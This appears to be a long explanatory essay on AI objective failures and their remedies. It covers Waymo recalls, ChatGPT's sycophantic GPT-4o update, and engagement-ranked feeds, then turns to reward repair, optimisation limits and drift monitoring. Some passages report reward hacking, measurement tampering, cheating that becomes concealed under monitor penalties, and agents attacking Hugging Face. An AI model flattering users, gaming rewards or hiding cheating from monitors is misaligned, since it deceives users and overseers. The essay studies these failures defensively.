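The fact that most of the counted incidents came after the software fix does not show that the fix failed. The first known case came less than two months before the update was finished. If the incidents counted afterwards cover a much longer period, most could fall after the fix even if the weekly rate dropped. Some may also have other causes, as in January. The weekly rate cannot be calculated from public figures because the regulator has kept the total count confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software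 Fix* (2026). The same blog quotes Waymo as saying it has received no citations since March.

Comparison with human drivers has the same problem. School Bus Fleet reports that Austin recorded thousands of illegal passes during the school year, the vast majority by people. But there are far more human drivers, so the count is weak evidence of which kind of driver is more likely to stop. A fair comparison would need the number of times each kind encountered a stopped bus.

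### Closed freeway lanes and police hand signals

Waymo's problem with freeway construction zones also recurred after a fix. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 cases. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps into construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars near San Francisco drove between traffic cones into lanes with active work. Waymo says the software wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

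By 29 June, Waymo had updated all its driverless cars to recognise these zones better, give them a higher priority and slow down inside them. Another 11 incidents in closed lanes followed between 1 October and 9 November, as Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. California barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide.

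On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) says the company is still working on a remedy. The other concerns police officers and emergency workers who direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions before something briefly blocked the officer from view. Waymo completed the update for this second recall on 6 November.

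The public evidence on these cases supports only limited conclusions about cause:

| Failure | What the evidence establishes | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| School buses, autumn 2025 | By Waymo's account, changed predictions triggered a feature for clearing the way | Whether engineers wrote the faulty priority or training produced it |
| School bus, January 2026 | A remote assistant gave a wrong answer before the car moved | The probable cause |
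| Freeway construction, spring 2026 | By Waymo's account, wrong priorities, poor recognition or both | Which fault affected which car |
| Closed freeway lanes, autumn 2026 | Cars entered and kept driving in closed lanes | Why this continued after the June update |
| Hand signals, 2026 | Something hid the officer before the collision | How the software treated the interruption |

Distribution shift could plausibly explain some of the freeway cases, because construction zones are unusual and vary widely. But the filings do not describe the training data, and a badly written rule could produce the same behaviour.

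Judged by harm, these cases rank fairly low so far. Waymo reported no collisions from the school bus defect and no injuries from the closed lanes, and it says its cars have 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. The failures also came to light within weeks. Worryingly, similar behaviour returned after the company had explained and fixed it. Restricting where the cars drive is much faster than finding a lasting remedy. When an empty car met an impassable flood on 20 April, for example, Waymo changed its operations the same day, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*.

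### ChatGPT's flattering update

A failure at OpenAI gives more direct evidence of a badly chosen objective. On 25 April 2025, the company updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users complained that the updated model flattered them and endorsed poor ideas, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said that the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

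OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that the changes in the update had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. A simplified version of such a reward is:

r = quality + w × approval

In an invented example, a candid answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the reward is quality plus w times approval, the flattering answer gets the higher reward once w exceeds 0.5. Setting w to zero would avoid this but would discard useful information, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

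OpenAI blamed a combination of changes, including some related to memory and newer data. It did not publish an experiment that removed only the ratings, so it is uncertain how much of the flattery they caused. Still, OpenAI itself identified a change in the reward as a likely cause, which is much stronger evidence than an outsider's guess from the model's behaviour.

The model had done well in tests before release and in a trial with a small number of users. A trial that measures whether people like a model is a poor check on a reward that already favours being liked. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery among those it used to decide on releases.

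About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so even a small harm per conversation could have added up. The failure was unusually easy to notice, and OpenAI took about a day to reverse it once it decided to. A milder version that raised approval without making users laugh could have lasted much longer.

### Ranking posts by engagement

Social media companies have used a similar target for years. Their systems rank posts by predicted engagement, such as clicks, likes and replies. Engagement is easy to record, but it doesn't always reflect what people want to see, because they also reply to things that annoy them.

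Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested what this does to the posts people see. In February 2023, they collected posts that Twitter's ranking had chosen for about 800 users, along with posts the same users would have seen in chronological order. The users then rated both sets. Among political posts, the results were:

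| | Chosen by the ranking | Chronological |
|---|---|---|
| Posts expressing anger | 62% | 52% |
| Posts hostile to the other political side | 46% | 38% |

Users said the posts the ranking selected made them feel worse about their political opponents. They slightly preferred the selected posts overall, but not the political ones. Ranking by what users said they wanted to see reduced angry and hostile posts, which suggests the problem was the original ranking's target. But this alternative may also have shown users more posts they already agreed with, so stated preferences are an imperfect proxy too.

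Each user rated both sets, so differences between users cannot explain these results. The results show what the ranking promoted on one platform at one time and people's immediate reactions, but they do not show lasting harm. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 US election. Those users spent less time on the platforms, but their political polarisation did not change significantly.

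The case for taking engagement ranking seriously therefore rests on its reach and duration. It affects billions of choices about what to show, over many years, and no individual choice looks like a malfunction. The total harm depends greatly on whether the harm per choice is tiny or close to zero, and these experiments cannot determine which it is.

### Today's harm and tomorrow's

A rough comparison of the main types of failure, using the four tests, looks like this:

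| Failure | How often | Documented harm | Time unseen | Ease of undoing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor label or target | Potentially in every decision | Sick patients passed over, hostile posts promoted | Often years | The target is easy to change, but missed care is hard to make up |
| Distribution shift and bad input data | Common, but no reliable rate | False alarms, missed or wrong diagnoses | From days to years | Developers can retrain or restrict the system |
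| Reward hacking | From under 1% to over 60% of runs in one set of tests, depending on the model | Mostly faulty or destructive work | Short if someone checks the work | Varies with what the system can access |
| Measurement tampering | Mostly seen in tests | Little outside tests | Potentially indefinite, because the readings look normal | Hard if nobody kept an independent record |

On one view, poor targets and distribution shift cause most of the harm today. They affect ordinary predictive systems that hospitals, courts and companies already use on millions of people, and neither requires the system to behave cleverly. The first version of Epic's sepsis model, for example, was a logistic regression. The reports on medical devices also support this view, because data problems far outnumber all other problems in them.

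Poor labels are easier to detect than tampering, because researchers can compare them with better records, whereas successful tampering removes the evidence. This biases the comparison towards poor labels, but tampering still cannot plausibly have mattered more so far. Most deployed predictive models have no way to alter their own sensors, and many were in use long before AI agents could edit the files that score them.

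The opposing view concerns future harm. As systems become more capable, they may find more ways to exploit a proxy, and companies give them access to more equipment, code and money. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which a simple model such as a logistic regression could not have done.

The low cheating rates of some of the newest models are a good reason to doubt that the problem must grow, but total harm depends on more than the cheating rate. If the share of tasks with cheating falls from 8 to 0.8 per cent and agents do ten times as many tasks, the total harm stays the same. Giving agents more access also raises the harm per failure, and a system that alters its own measurements can delay detection.

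A clean record offers limited reassurance about rare events. If agents complete a million independent tasks without a serious case of tampering, the true rate could still be as high as about three in a million, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. At a billion tasks a year, that rate would mean about 3,000 cases a year. The calculation assumes that people noticed every case, which is doubtful for tampering in particular.

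The two views overlap. ChatGPT's flattery, for example, came from a poor target and was also a case of reward hacking. Better optimisation makes a poor target more dangerous, so improving targets addresses part of both problems.

The first view has much better evidence for harm so far. The second is a reasonable forecast, and the right priority depends on what a system can do. A hospital that buys a risk score should worry first about what the score was trained to predict and whether it works on local patients. A company whose agents can change the code that scores them should already treat tampering as a leading risk, even if it has never caught an agent tampering.

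## Repairing the objective and limiting its optimisation

Developers who suspect that an objective is wrong can improve it or optimise it less. Some repairs address one known fault. Re-rendering a robot's video, for example, addresses the fault of giving credit for moving the wrong object. Robust training prepares a policy for changed conditions but still optimises the objective as written. More general remedies either gather more information about what the designers want or keep the policy close to behaviour they already trust.

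### Inverse reward design

Designers write a reward function with particular situations in mind, and it may be a poor guide in others. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) therefore treats the written reward as evidence about the intended goal rather than as its definition. In the paper's example, a robot has to reach a target across dirt and grass. Its designer never thought of lava and set no penalty for crossing it, so a robot that optimises the reward as written may drive through lava.

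The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well in the setting they have in mind:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ e^(β × V)

V is the average true reward a robot would earn in that setting by following the written reward, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability of each possible true reward.

Suppose that lava is equally likely to be harmless or to carry a 3-point penalty, and that β is 1. The designer can write a reward that ignores lava or one that penalises it, and chooses the first. If the design setting has no lava, both rewards produce the same behaviour, so the choice leaves the probability that lava is harmful at 50 per cent.

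Suppose that lava lies across a shortcut worth 1 point. A reward that ignores lava has a value of 1 if lava is harmless and −2 if it is harmful. A reward that penalises lava sends the robot around it, for a value of 0. The designer would ignore lava with a probability of 73 per cent if it were harmless and 12 per cent if it were harmful. If the reward ignores lava, the probability that lava is harmful therefore falls to 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.73), or 14 per cent. This inference holds only if the designer considered lava when writing the reward.

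The robot still has to act on these probabilities. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues drew a sample of possible rewards and gave each step of a path the lowest score it received under any of them. Maximising the average over all possible rewards instead would ignore the uncertainty, because it is the same as maximising one averaged reward.

They tested this in a grid world whose training map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and whose test maps were 5 per cent lava. In the harder version, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 numbers for each square, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. It still entered lava less often than a robot that followed the written reward literally. In another test, two sensors agreed about every square in training, but lava looked like the target to only one of them. The robot headed for the target that both sensors recognised. It did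 worse when the written reward depended on a classifier trained only on familiar terrain, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

People need to supply little beyond the reward and an accurate account of the settings they considered. But a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar also avoids good surprises, such as a pot of gold. The method also requires solving a planning problem for many possible rewards, which is slow in complex environments. These candidate rewards must include the true reward or something close to it. A greenhouse controller that reads only a thermometer and a clock has no candidate reward that depends on soil moisture, so it cannot infer that the growers care about water.

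### Learning or correcting a reward from comparisons

People can supply the missing information by comparing examples of behaviour. The formula that Christiano and colleagues used to predict a person's choice between two clips depends only on the difference between the clips' total rewards, R₁ and R₂:

P(person prefers clip 1) = 1 / (1 + e^(R₂ − R₁))

If the clips are equally long, adding a constant to the reward at every step does not change the predicted preferences, so comparisons cannot determine that constant. This is harmless if every run lasts the same time. But if a policy can end a run early, the constant can determine whether continuing yields more reward than stopping. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a related mismatch, in which developers fit the reward to compare runs but use it to train a policy, which may then perform worse than it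 could.

In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and typically took three to five seconds to compare two clips. Each task needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. People can compare only a small share of the possible pairs, since 1,000 clips form almost 500,000 pairs. The researchers chose the pairs for which several reward models' predictions differed most, but this made results worse on some tasks. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) uses a vision-language model to label clips of a simulated robot arm, which saves human time but makes the reward depend on how that model labels the clips.

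Learning a whole reward from comparisons is wasteful if the written one is mostly right. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the written reward and learn a correction g:

new reward = written reward + g

They train a policy on the current reward, then ask for comparisons between its runs and those of a reference policy, which can be a simple set of rules. They fit the correction g to the answers and repeat. Training discourages changes to g where the written reward already ranks a pair correctly. Where the written reward ranks a pair wrongly, training tends to lower the worse run's reward rather than raise the better run's. In the boat race, for example, g would mainly reduce the points for circling. This suits reward hacking, because the harmful errors are usually rewards that are too high.

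On reward-hacking benchmarks that include Pan and colleagues' simulations, the method consistently matched or beat learning a reward from scratch, and needed substantially fewer comparisons. But the researchers generated the answers to those comparisons with the same preference formula they used to fit the correction, and real people's choices may not follow that formula as closely.

### Constraints and Lagrange multipliers

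Sometimes designers know how much of something they can tolerate but not how to weigh it against everything else. They can then set a limit d on its average amount, C(π), and maximise the expected reward J(π) subject to that limit. The usual method introduces a Lagrange multiplier λ, which acts as an adjustable penalty:

J(π) − λ × (C(π) − d)

Training alternates between improving the policy for the current λ and updating λ. The update raises λ when the policy exceeds the limit and lowers it, but never below zero, when the policy stays under the limit.

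In the greenhouse example with a squared temperature error, a fuel penalty of λ puts the best reading λ degrees below 22. If the unheated reading is 12 degrees, each degree of warming takes two units of fuel and the growers allow 16 units per step, training adjusts λ as follows:

| λ | Best reading | Fuel used | Next change to λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 degrees | 18 units | Up |
| 2 | 20 degrees | 16 units | None |
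| 3 | 19 degrees | 14 units | Down |

With a constraint, the growers choose the limit and training finds the weight. They still have to think of every quantity that needs a limit and measure it correctly, so constraints don't solve the specification problem, as Laidlaw and colleagues point out. A limit on an average also allows occasional severe violations.

A fixed penalty can be less effective than expected because some training methods cancel out its size. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method for training language models, runs a task several times, subtracts the group's mean reward from each result and divides by the group's standard deviation. If seven attempts earn 1 and an eighth breaks a rule and earns −1, the eighth gets a standardised score of −2.65, and it would get the same score if the penalty were eight times as large.

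The penalty also has no effect in groups without a violation, so training on those groups still favours attempts that skip a safety check. *TAP* (2026) tested penalties four and eight times as large. Even where violations became rarer, the agent did not check more often before acting.

Penalties also depend on detection. *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) finds that penalising detected cheating can replace open cheating with concealed cheating, unless the monitor rarely misses concealed cheating.

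### Early stopping and quantilisation

If developers cannot correct the objective, they can stop optimising it before the true reward falls. Gao and colleagues' curve for choosing the best of n samples shows which mistakes are cheaper. If training stops at x times the ideal distance from the base policy, it keeps this share of the largest possible gain:

x × (2 − x)

Stopping at either half or one and a half times the ideal distance keeps 75 per cent of the gain. Going much further can lose all of it, so a developer who is very unsure where the peak lies should stop early.

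Finding the point where the true reward peaks requires a measure of success other than the proxy, such as fresh human judgements at regular intervals. These judgements help less if the true reward drops suddenly, as it did in some of Pan and colleagues' simulations, because the drop can happen between two checks.

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilisation in 2016 as another way to limit optimisation. A quantiliser ranks the actions the base policy might take by their proxy reward, keeps the top fraction q, and chooses from it at random in proportion to the base policy's probabilities. No outcome becomes more than 1/q times as likely as under the base policy, so the quantiliser causes at most 1/q times as much harm on average.

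The greenhouse's base policy tampers with the reading, warming only the thermometer, on one night in 1,000. Choosing from the top 10 per cent of nights raises that share to 1 per cent and eliminates nights without heat. Choosing from the top 1 per cent raises it to 10 per cent, and choosing from the top 0.1 per cent leaves only tampering. Each cutoff limits how much the share can grow, to tenfold for the top 10 per cent, for example. The exponential formula for a KL penalty has no such fixed cap, so tampering can take over.

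The guarantee is useful only if the base policy's average harm would still be acceptable when multiplied by 1/q. It also weakens quickly if a system makes many choices in a row. With q at 10 per cent for each of ten successive choices, a harmful sequence could become up to ten billion times as likely, provided that this doesn't take its probability above 1. Applying the limit to whole plans avoids this compounding, but the system then has to compare whole plans in advance.

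### Ensembles and shared errors

Developers can also limit optimisation by training several reward models and distrusting scores on which they disagree. If three models score an outcome 5.0, 5.2 and 0.8, a developer might use the lowest score or subtract a penalty for the spread. This catches errors that arise by chance in one model.

It does not catch errors that all the models share. Suppose each of K models has an error with a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between any two errors is ρ. The standard deviation of their average error is:

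√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/K)

If the models' errors each have a standard deviation of 1 and a pairwise correlation of 0.5, averaging five models reduces the standard deviation to 0.77, and no number of models can bring it below 0.71. Models that learn from the same camera may all misclassify a hovering hand as a grasp, and their agreement would then look like confirmation.

The language-model test in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) included an ensemble, which raised the true reward only slightly above that of the base policy.

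### A guarantee from correlation

A proxy is usually a reasonable guide to behaviour that its designers have seen, so Laidlaw and colleagues call a reward a proxy if its correlation r with the true reward is positive across the states and actions that a base policy visits. In their definition, reward hacking occurs if a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

This excludes rewards that were never sensible, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. It also allows a proxy to be badly wrong in situations that the base policy never reaches. For instance, average speed predicts journey times well while people drive normally, but not once cars park on the ramp.

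The definition leads to a lower bound on how much the true reward improves. Let L be how many times as often the new policy visits a given state and action as the base policy does. The variance of L under the base policy is the chi-squared divergence, χ², which is zero if the two policies visit everything equally often. With both gains measured in standard deviations of the respective reward under the base policy, the bound is:

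true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √χ²]

If r is 0.8 and the proxy gain is 1.5, a policy with a χ² of 4 improves the true reward by at least 0.375 standard deviations. If the same proxy gain requires a χ² of 9, the lower bound is −0.375, so the true reward may have fallen.

The bound suggests training on the proxy reward minus a penalty proportional to √χ², with a smaller penalty when the correlation is higher. The bound holds only if the new policy stays within the states and actions that the base policy sometimes visits. A policy with a positive bound is guaranteed to improve on the base policy, but there is no guarantee that any policy will have one.

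Chi-squared divergence penalises rare behaviour much more than KL divergence does. In the heavy-tailed example, the policy that gets more than 1,000 in 1 per cent of runs has a KL divergence of only 0.15. Its chi-squared divergence is about 100,000, because the policy raises the probability of that outcome ten-million-fold, from one in a billion to 1 per cent.

### Penalising states visited rather than actions chosen

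Language-model developers usually penalise changes in the probability of each action relative to a base policy. But in longer tasks, small changes in action can add up to a large change in outcome. Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of a policy that controls a patient's insulin. If it gives slightly less than the base policy at each step, the patient's glucose eventually goes far outside the healthy range. They also prove that, in general, almost no penalty on actions alone can guarantee a minimum improvement in true reward.

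They therefore penalise differences in the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy visits each state or state-action pair, with later visits counting for less. Calculating this difference directly is infeasible in a large environment, so they train a second network, called a discriminator, to tell the two policies' visits apart, and use its output to estimate the penalty.

The researchers tested the method on traffic, pandemic and glucose simulations from Pan and colleagues' work, and on a grid world in which a robot waters tomatoes. The grid world's proxy also rewards the robot for standing in a sprinkler, where every tomato appears to be watered. In the glucose task, the proxy emphasised cost and the true reward was the patient's health, the reverse of Pan and colleagues' choice. The figures are median true rewards over five training runs, using whichever divergence and penalty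 strength worked best:

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base policy) | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Proxy, penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Proxy, penalty on visits | −1.15 | −10.24 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

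Without a penalty, every policy ended up worse than the base policy. Penalising visits worked better than penalising actions in all four tasks. The margin was wide for glucose, where penalising actions did not help. These results are good evidence for the argument about accumulated changes.

The case for chi-squared over KL divergence is weaker. KL gave the best result in the pandemic task. In the traffic task, however, one KL penalty on visits was very unstable, with a median of −1.34 and a standard deviation of 22.6 across runs. In a test with a language model, where the two kinds of penalty are equivalent, chi-squared scored 16.94 and KL 16.81, a difference smaller than the KL runs' standard deviation of 0.27.

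All these figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the penalty strength using the true reward. A developer who could measure the true reward well enough to do this would have less need for a proxy.

### Training against the worst plausible reward

Liu and colleagues start from the same definition but do not commit to one proxy. They consider every reward function that has correlation r with the proxy under the base policy, and train the policy to do as well as possible under the least favourable one:

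maximise over policies: the lowest expected reward among all such reward functions

For a given policy, they find that worst reward with three Lagrange multipliers, which hold its correlation, mean and variance at fixed values. The solution gives a tighter bound, in the same units as before:

true gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − proxy gain²)

In the example with r at 0.8, a proxy gain of 1.5 and a χ² of 4, the tighter bound raises the guaranteed gain from 0.375 to 0.41. Both this bound and Laidlaw and colleagues' bound are positive exactly when the proxy gain exceeds √(1 − r²) × √χ². The same policies therefore have a positive guaranteed gain under either bound, but their ranking can differ.

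A second version assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and acceleration. This assumption rules out implausible rewards and lets developers see which weights would do the most damage.

Liu and colleagues tested their methods on the same kinds of task as Laidlaw and colleagues, again with five runs each. Their policies had higher worst-case rewards than those from Laidlaw and colleagues' method and were competitive on the true reward. The worst-case result is partly expected, since the new methods optimise worst-case reward. Liu and colleagues also scored traffic and pandemic policies on 1,000 sampled reward functions at each of several correlations. The general version had a higher average and less variation across a wide range of correlations. The version with known features lost some of its advantage when the true reward depended on features it had not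 been given.

Part of the improvement came from a simpler change, training the discriminator more thoroughly. Laidlaw and colleagues had updated theirs only a few times per round, so it underestimated how unusual some behaviour was. More training made their original method safer too, but required more computing. The estimate still improves slowly with data. In Liu and colleagues' error bound, the term that depends on sample size shrinks with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving that term takes 16 times as many samples.

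Developers must also choose r without knowing the true reward. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. They acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose r. If the real correlation is lower than the chosen value, the guarantee no longer applies.

### Discounting uncertain rewards

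Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, reduces an action's score when its value is uncertain:

score = μ / [1 + λ(ασₘ + βσₕ)]

Here μ is the average value estimated by five models, σₘ is the disagreement among those models, and σₕ is the disagreement among human judges. The constants λ, α and β set how much disagreement lowers the score, and Singha used 2, 0.5 and 0.5. An action with an estimated value of 4 and disagreements of 0.5 and 1.5 then scores 1.33, which is lower than the score of 2 for an action with an estimated value of 2 and no disagreement.

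When values are negative, uncertainty makes a bad action look better under this formula. An action valued at −6 with the same disagreements scores −2, which is higher than the score of −3 for an action valued at −3 with no uncertainty. Singha's proof that uncertainty lowers the score covers only positive values.

The main tests were grid worlds with a goal worth 10 points and traps that appeared to be worth 4. In the last 100 episodes on the largest grid, an ordinary learning algorithm entered traps about 4,290 times and Singha's method entered them 274 times. A standard constrained optimisation method did no better than the ordinary algorithm, with about 4,301 visits. In a smaller grid, an ensemble without discounting only reduced trap visits from 16.2 to 14.8, while the full method reduced them to about zero. Estimating uncertainty evidently helps little unless it changes what the policy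 optimises.

In the largest grid, the agent seems to have learned to avoid traps without regularly reaching the goal. Its average observed reward fell from 165.87 to 1.23. A large fall was intended, because most of the original reward came from traps, but an agent that regularly reached the 10-point goal should have scored more than 1.23. In the smaller grid, the true return improved from −19.8 to −4.0 but stayed negative. The paper reports a gap of 3.2 between observed and true return there, although its own averages, 9.1 and −4.0, differ by 13.1.

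Singha simulated the human judges and made one of them especially inconsistent at traps, so disagreement between judges marked the places the agent needed to avoid. Real judges may confidently agree that a trap looks good. Singha also tested the method on two simulated walking robots, where it avoided the unstable movements that earned other policies high rewards. Training takes two to three times as much computation as training a single model.

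### When the base policy is poor

Staying close to a base policy works best when that policy is already good. In Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic and glucose tasks, the best penalty on visits achieved about 85 per cent of the improvement from training on the true reward, but only 21 per cent in the pandemic task. A better policy may need to act in ways that the base policy almost never does, and the penalty discourages such behaviour whether it is harmful or useful.

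Weakening the penalty for departing from the base policy allows more improvement but also more exploitation of the proxy. Developers can instead start from a better base policy, for example by training on good demonstrations, or collect comparisons that correct the reward for unfamiliar behaviour. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues designed their method for cases without a strong base policy. It uses the reference policy for comparison and does not require the learned policy to stay close to it. This leaves more room for improvement but relies on people to notice when the learned policy behaves worse.

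## Tests before release and monitoring in use

Repairing an objective does not guarantee that it is right, so developers also need ways to notice when it is wrong. A failure does less harm if it is found before release, when developers lose little more than the time to fix it. But use also exposes the system to situations that no tester thought of.

### Measures that training never uses

Developers need at least one measure of success that has no influence on training. In the drawer experiments, Luo and colleagues took this measure from the simulator and counted each type of failure separately.

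A score on held-out cases becomes less reliable the more often developers use it to choose between versions. If they train 50 versions and release the one that scores highest, they select partly for luck. To measure how good the chosen version is, they need a second set of cases that they don't use until they have chosen.

Test cases drawn at random from the training data cover only the conditions in that data. Stress tests add new conditions, such as blurred images. Local validation uses records from the place that will use the model. The Epic sepsis scores showed that this matters for thresholds as well as accuracy.

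### Silent trials

In a silent trial, a model runs on new cases as they arrive, but the people making decisions do not see its output. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one for a model that predicts from ultrasound images whether an infant's swollen kidney will need surgery. The model's AUROC was 0.90 on a random fifth of the original data but 0.50 in the silent trial, where the model classified all 523 kidneys as obstructed.

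The new patients were younger, and more of their obstructed kidneys were on the right. Giving the model age and side as inputs raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The main cause of the low AUROC was that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Converting the new images to JPEG raised the AUROC to 0.84. After retraining on both sets of data, the model scored 0.92 in a second silent trial. Further testing on the original images could not have revealed the fault, because they were all JPEG files.

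A silent trial cannot show what happens once people act on the output. Liu and colleagues point out that accurate models can still fail to improve outcomes. They cite an observational study that suggested Wisconsin's warning system for school dropouts had weak or no effect on students. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes a review that found no clear guidelines for running silent trials and wide variation in their methods.

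### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial, independently. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still leaves a 5 per cent chance of a clean record satisfies:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, then with 95 per cent confidence its failure rate is no higher than about 3/n. A developer therefore needs about 30,000 trials without a failure to support a claim of at most one failure in 10,000. One failure raises the requirement to about 47,000 trials, and two raise it to about 63,000.

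Even a good system can fail this test. A system that fails once in 100,000 trials, one-tenth of the claimed rate, has a 26 per cent chance of at least one failure in 30,000 trials.

The rule also shows that small subgroups provide only weak evidence. Kwong and colleagues report that their final model caught 100 per cent of obstructed kidneys in girls, with an interval from 100 to 100 per cent, but there were only six such kidneys. With so few cases, the exact formula is more accurate than the approximation, and it gives an upper limit of 39 per cent for the miss rate.

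The rule of three, which gives an upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate after n trials without a failure, at 95 per cent confidence, assumes that the trials are independent and resemble actual use. Replaying 300 road scenes 100 times each therefore gives much less evidence than testing 30,000 different scenes. Distribution shift violates the second assumption. If 300 of 30,000 greenhouse trials without a failure took place on frosty nights, the bound for frosty nights alone is 3/300, or 1 per cent. In a winter when half the nights have frost, the overall failure rate could be about 0.5 per cent, 50 times the 0.01 per cent the developer claimed. If no trial took place on a frosty night, the rule gives no bound for frosty nights.

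A software update, like a change of season, can make earlier driving records a poor guide to later performance. For example, the miles Waymo's cars drove without incident before the release that led to the school bus failures were weak evidence of how the cars would drive after it.

### A two-sample test for drift

Once a system is in use, its operators can check whether recent inputs still look like the old ones. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, did this for two models that read chest X-rays:

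1. Take 200 reference images and 200 recent ones, and use the model's internal representation to describe each image with 64 numbers.
2. Calculate how far apart the two groups are. The researchers used maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which transforms the numbers and compares the groups' averages.
3. Mix the 400 images, split them at random into two groups of 200 and calculate the distance again. Repeat this 999 times.
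4. Count the random splits, b, with a distance at least as large as the real one. The p-value is (1 + b)/1,000, and a value of 0.05 or less triggers an alarm.

If nothing has changed, the real split is equivalent to a random one, so the test gives a false alarm about 5 per cent of the time. The researchers tried 30 artificial changes to the images, such as blur and altered brightness. The test raised an alarm in 97 per cent of cases when it used the internal representation and in 52 per cent when it used the models' outputs. With unaltered images, each version gave one or two false alarms in 30 tests.

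The more sensitive test was not always more useful. Badea and colleagues also altered the internal representation only in directions that the model's final layer does not use, so every output stayed the same to within rounding error. The representation test still raised an alarm all six times, while the output test never did. Changes in average predicted probability also gave the best estimate of how much the probabilities had worsened, although the representation test better estimated losses in AUROC. An alarm is therefore a reason to investigate, and the choice of what to monitor should depend on which type of harm matters.

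### False alarms add up

A test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, run daily for 30 days, has a 79 per cent chance of at least one false alarm if the days are independent. Testing 14 inputs separately gives a 51 per cent chance on a single day. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which restores the overall rate but makes real changes harder to detect.

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, compared common detectors over simulated 30-day periods. The data came from a census rather than sensors, and the drift was a gradual shift of 20 years in people's ages. With 200 records a day, the results were:

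| Detector | False-alarm days out of 30 | Days of drift with an alarm | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population stability index | 1.6 | 84% | 2.6 days |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 0.2 | 90% | 2.0 days |
| Least-squares density difference | 0.2 | 74% | 3.6 days |
| MMD | 0.0 | 0% | Never detected |

The population stability index, which compares histograms, gave a false alarm every day with only 50 records. MMD worked well on X-rays but missed this drift completely, and Singh attributes the miss to MMD's default settings. Singh reports that the Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms, but the detailed counts in the paper are the same with and without it.

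Some detectors monitor the model's errors instead of its inputs. *What Changed?* (2026) found that two of these, DDM and EDDM, raised alarms on unchanging data at every setting tried. Others could avoid these false alarms, but then responded to a harmless change in the mix of inputs as if the model needed retraining.

*A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes how Clalit, an Israeli health organisation, used input monitoring to detect drift in one of 48 inputs to a model that predicts hospital admissions. The input had too little influence to affect the predictions much. Waiting for outcomes would have been slow, because the model predicts admissions over a year.

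### Unfamiliar inputs and changing outputs

A drift test compares groups of cases, whereas a detector of unfamiliar inputs judges each case as it arrives. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, built one for chest X-rays at two NHS trusts. A pretrained network converts each X-ray into a list of numbers, and principal component analysis reduces the list to the main directions in which X-rays differ. The detector then measures how many standard deviations the X-ray lies from the average in each direction, and adds the squares:

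T² = z₁² + z₂² + … + zₖ²

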